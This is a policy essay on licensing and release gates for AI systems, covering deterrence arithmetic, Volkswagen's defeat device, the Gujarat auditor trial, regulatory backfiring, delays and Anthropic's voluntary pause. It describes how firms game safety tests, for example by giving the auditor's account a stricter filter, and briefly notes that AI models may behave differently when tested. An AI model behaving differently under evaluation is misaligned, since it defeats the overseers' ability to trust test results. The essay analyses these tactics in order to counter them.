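Suppose a filter good enough to block 950 of the regulator's 1,000 requests costs Tarnside $250,000 a year, and the fine for running a weaker one is $1 million. Tarnside saves money by cheating if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If it would also lose its licence, and with it two years of profit at $400,000 a year, the total penalty, F, rises to $1.8 million and the break-even chance falls to about 14%.

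The regulator can also raise p. If it sends disguised requests from ordinary customer accounts four times a year, and each round has a 30% chance of exposing a weak filter, the chance of catching Tarnside within the year is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. The expected loss is then about $1.4 million, more than five times the cost of the good filter. Raising the fine to $50 million would deter Tarnside much less, because it couldn't pay that amount.

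Large developers can pay their fines, so the size of the fine matters more for them. Suppose launching a week early is worth $50 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't outweigh that gain even if California caught every violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, so an 8.3% chance of paying it would be enough to offset the gain. The formula leaves out reputation, conscience and staff who refuse to lie, so it probably overstates how often companies cheat. It is most useful for finding penalties that are too small to deter cheating.

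A process gate makes C much smaller, because compliance requires less. If the licence requires only that Tarnside run a safety classifier, a free one might cost $20,000 a year to install and operate. The better filter costs $230,000 more and gives Tarnside no extra legal protection. A rival that saves that money can undercut Tarnside's prices by nearly 6%, so a conscientious host may lose customers. Similarly, if any approved biology test qualifies, companies will tend to buy the cheapest, and evaluators who seldom find anything wrong will get the most business.

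### Raising the score without raising safety

An outcome gate rules out the useless filter, but it gives Tarnside a reason to raise its score by any available method.

One way to pass is to train to the test. Suppose Tarnside tunes its filter on the regulator's 200 practice questions until it blocks 99% of requests written in that style, but only 70% of other requests. If 90% of the secret questions share the style, the filter will block about 961 of 1,000 and pass. If only a fifth of real attackers write that way, it will block about 76% of all attackers' requests. Tarnside can do this without lying or falsifying any records. The regulator can make it harder by having different people write the practice questions and the secret ones.

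A company can also keep retaking the test until a lucky sample of questions gives it a pass. Tarnside's engineers may not think of this as cheating, since software teams normally run a test after every change and stop when it passes. Counting the attempts, as suggested earlier, would give companies a reason to test less while they are building the filter, because they would have to report every run. A regulator should therefore count only formal attempts and let companies practise as often as they like on separate questions.

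Companies can also move effort away from risks that the test doesn't measure. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in employment, where an employee with two tasks will neglect the one that doesn't earn a bonus. Suppose Tarnside's engineers divide their time equally between biology and chemistry, and the filter catches 90 of every 100 dangerous requests in each. If the release test covers only biology, they move most of their time there. The filter then catches 96 in biology and 80 in chemistry, for a total of 176 out of 200, compared with 180 before the rule. To prevent this, the regulator could publish a long list of subjects and choose which ones to test at random.

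### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a product that performed well only under test. From 2008 to 2015 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory, where the car stands on rollers and nobody steers, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

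Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed emissions tests in a California state laboratory.

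The researchers published these results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a repair that made little difference. It confessed in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A huge penalty doesn't deter a company that thinks it is very unlikely to be caught. Volkswagen's American settlements of 2016 and 2017 for cheating on emissions tests were worth up to $19 billion, or more than $30,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars affected. Cheating could hardly have been worth that much to the company, so the people responsible presumably thought they would never get caught.

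Tarnside could cheat by applying a stricter filter to the auditor's account, just as a carmaker could program a car to behave differently under test. Auditors could check for this by sending test requests from ordinary accounts, which is like testing the car on the road. Unlike a car, an AI model may behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to, in which case there is no engineer who could admit to having done it.

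The Volkswagen case also supports requiring approval before release. The regulators got the truth by withholding permission for the next product, and an AI regulator could do the same with any company that needs approval for its next model or filter.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

An outside auditor can catch such tricks, but may prefer not to if the company chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in a randomised trial in Gujarat, India.

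Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

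The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four changes.

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
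- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Its auditors reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

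Average plant pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator punished serious violations harshly, sometimes by cutting off a plant's electricity.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, without back-checks a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment auditors could still attract clients by being known as lenient. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

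#### What AI regulators could copy

Back-checks should work even better for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions can change between two visits, but a second auditor can run the same questions on the same version of Tarnside's filter. If a limited audit costs $120,000, the figure used earlier, and a second team repeats one in five, the checks add an average of $24,000 per audit. Attempts to break a filter are harder to compare, because two skilled attackers may get different results even if both report honestly.

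Central payment is also easy to copy. Each applicant would pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which would pay the auditors. Sexton warns that auditors could become rubber stamps if AI companies pay them. To prevent this, Anthropic's draft bill forbids payment that depends on the result. That seems too weak, because a company could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The auditors promised in the White House accord have the same problem, since each company hires its own. California's AB 1, under which the state would assign evaluators, is closer to the Gujarat design.

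Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and some may have worked for the developer before, so there might be only two or three to choose from. Random assignment would work better for hosts like Tarnside, whose filters need a less specialised test.

Paying auditors for accuracy requires the most caution. The colleges in Gujarat measured a physical quantity with standard instruments, but two AI auditors who use the same bad test will agree with each other and both earn the bonus. Accreditation isn't enough either, since Gujarat already certified its auditors and still got false reports.

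### How a duty on one company can make another do less

Earlier sections suggested that a regulator could require a licence from anyone who hosts a listed open-weight model. Rules aimed only at the last company in the chain can reduce safety, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In its mathematical model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI model and a second company adapts it for customers. If the law sets a low safety standard for the second company alone, the developer may cut its own safety work so much that the product ends up less safe than with no rule.

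In the simplest version, the developer brings the product to safety level g. The second company, here a host, then raises it to level h. Safer products earn more, and each step costs more than the last. If the two companies share the revenue equally and the paper's constants all equal 1, their profits are

Developer: h/2 − g²

Host: h/2 − (h − g)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point its own costs rise faster than its half of the revenue. The product's total safety is therefore 0.50 units.

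Suppose the law requires the host to reach 0.49. The developer can choose to do nothing, knowing that the host will make up the difference to stay in business. This saves the developer 0.0625 in costs and reduces its revenue by only 0.005. The host does all the work and keeps almost no profit.

| Rule | Developer's contribution to safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Host's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
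| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Host must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Host must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, host must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the host reduces safety. A lower standard has no effect, and one at or above the level the companies would reach without it can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type in which both companies get a share of the revenue has at least one standard that reduces safety.

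In the last row, where the law sets suitable standards for both companies, safety doubles and both earn a third more than with no rule. Each company is willing to do more if it can rely on the other, but without the law neither can hold the other to a promise.

*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company article by one of the researchers, compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but puts no duty on suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. The article also says that the mathematical model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

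Several of the model's assumptions fit Tarnside badly. The developer of a free open-weight model gets no share of Tarnside's revenue, but the proof requires both companies to get a share. A developer that charged hosts a royalty would fit much better. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. They may do so for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but few will pay extra for a filter that protects strangers from a pathogen. In the simple version of the model, a narrower range of standards backfires when customers will pay less for safety. The model also assumes that every company either meets the standard or leaves the market, so it doesn't account for cheating.

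The warning is still useful for designing a licence for hosts. If every host of a dangerous model has to filter it, the developer can start to treat safety as the hosts' job. A public list of dangerous models would partly correct this, since hosts would prefer unlisted models, which need no licence, and so developers would want to keep their models off the list. Requiring developers to test their models before publishing the weights would address the problem more directly.

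### Who can afford a licence

Lyons objects that established companies can afford approval much more easily than new ones. Suppose the tests, audit and paperwork cost $300,000 a year. That would take three-quarters of Tarnside's $400,000 profit but be negligible for a company with $20 billion in sales. Lyons adds that companies may have to standardise their products to meet the requirements, which would leave them fewer ways to compete.

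An incumbent might therefore welcome a licence. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt Altman's sincerity, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit.

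Laufer and colleagues offer a less cynical explanation. In their model, both companies can profit from a binding standard, so a company might ask for one even if it had no competitors to exclude. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but the details of a proposal are better evidence than the speech introducing it. A company that mainly wanted to exclude rivals would favour expensive paperwork for everyone, while one that wanted everybody to be careful should accept exemptions for small firms and a test that a newcomer can pass.

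Supporters reply that the rules would cover only frontier companies. Sexton would require vetting only for developers of frontier models, defined by training volume and capability, and wants the process to be light enough not to deter responsible competitors. This answers much of the objection for developers. If a new laboratory spends $100 million training a model, a $2 million evaluation adds 2% to that cost, so the computing bill is a far bigger barrier than the evaluation.

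But the exemption leaves companies like Tarnside free to run a dangerous model with no filter. It also gives companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. If the duties cost $3 million a year and begin at $500 million in revenue, a company approaching that line might put off some sales until January. Reducing the cost for hosts would be better than exempting them. This could be done by letting them share test results and setting licence fees in proportion to sales.

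### What a delay costs

Approval also takes time, and AI models age quickly. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues, the horizon grows during a wait of t days by a factor of

2^(t / 110)

since 3.6 months is about 110 days. METR found that public models could reach up to 27 hours on its new tasks. The three waiting periods in this table come from American proposals of 2026.

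| Wait | Source | Growth in time horizon during the wait | A 27-hour frontier would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | June executive order | 21% | 33 hours |
| 45 days | Senator Warner's bill | 33% | 36 hours |
| 90 days | Draft order that Trump rejected | 77% | 48 hours |

A company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't would launch a model well behind theirs. If every leading company waited equally long, none would lose its place, and customers would get each model three months later. The delay would still harm customers. A company trying to fix its software before attackers find the flaws, for example, would have to do without the best tool for three months unless the law gave it early access.

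Foreign competitors don't have to delay their releases. If American companies delayed every release by 90 days and nobody else did, open-weight models would trail the best public closed models in cyber skills by one to four months instead of four to seven. Some customers who switched to open models would then be using systems with weaker safeguards.

The total delay also depends on how quickly the regulator acts. Sexton points out that frontier models come out every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, or even decades if the rules are too strict. In June 2026 it approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. But much of the wait can overlap with the weeks developers already spend testing a finished model and preparing its launch. If the regulator tests the model during those weeks, a 30-day review might delay release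 by only a few days. A 90-day review is harder to fit into that time.

### Keeping a model inside the company, or out of a country

During the wait, a developer can still use its model internally, unless the law covers that. By launch day it may also have trained something better. If METR's trend continued, a company that waited 90 days could have an internal model with a time horizon 77% longer than that of the model it was releasing. A long wait before release therefore makes internal use more attractive and leaves outsiders less informed about the strongest systems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment among the things missing from the law, along with evidence of safety before release and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

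A developer can also avoid a country's release rules by not selling there. On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against legally requiring independent testing before release, partly because Britain might then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems, which companies give it voluntarily, if Britain created a new regulator.

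The more burdensome the rule, the more likely a company is to leave Britain. It would make no sense, for example, for a developer that earns $300 million a year from British customers to leave over a test that costs $5 million. The developer would more probably launch elsewhere first and come to Britain when the test was finished. Lyons says that European regulation has already delayed product launches. A late launch would still hurt Britain if criminals abroad had the model before British defenders did. The threat to leave altogether is more credible if the test forces a company to reveal secrets, or if officials can refuse approval for reasons the company can't predict.

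Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against a slow British approval process than against a cheap one that accepts foreign test results. If CAISI in Washington had already tested a model's capabilities, a British regulator could rely on those results and check only the filter. The developer would have little reason to leave, but Britain would depend on the quality of the American test.

Others in British politics disagree with Reynolds. Constantin reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, and that Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government tabled a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A power to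 inspect is milder than a duty to test before every release, but it would also apply to companies that can withdraw their products.

Even countries that want testing may each wait for another to require it first. If several large markets agreed to require it together, a developer would lose much more by withdrawing. If Britain accounted for 3% of a developer's sales and the group for 40%, leaving the group would cost the developer more than 13 times as much as leaving Britain. China would be the hardest country to include, and its absence would matter most. A few weeks after the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. The American restrictions couldn't prevent that release, though nothing suggests they caused it.

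### Anthropic's own gate

A company can also impose a release gate on itself. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

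The pause on releases works like an outcome gate, except that Anthropic sets the standard, can change it at any time, and decides whether it has complied. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access like an employee's, so they may be able to see whether the improvement is real, but they can't block a model's release.

Becker's formula can explain such a pause if F includes reputation. Amodei says that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, the company asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and those employers then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Investors may not object to a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading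 can't show why. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic had previously held Mythos back for four months.

The political scientist David Karpf doubts that this is enough. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's moral concerns and commercial interests can't be aligned, and notes that the company was not worried enough to delay its public share sale. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of AI companies to banking supervision, but Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei also wants legislation, including requirements for risk assessments, testing and audits.

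A voluntary release gate most affects a company that was already inclined to be careful. Its rivals can keep releasing models and take its customers, and each launch adds to the pressure on the company to lift its pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which the United States probably can't manage without an agreement with China.
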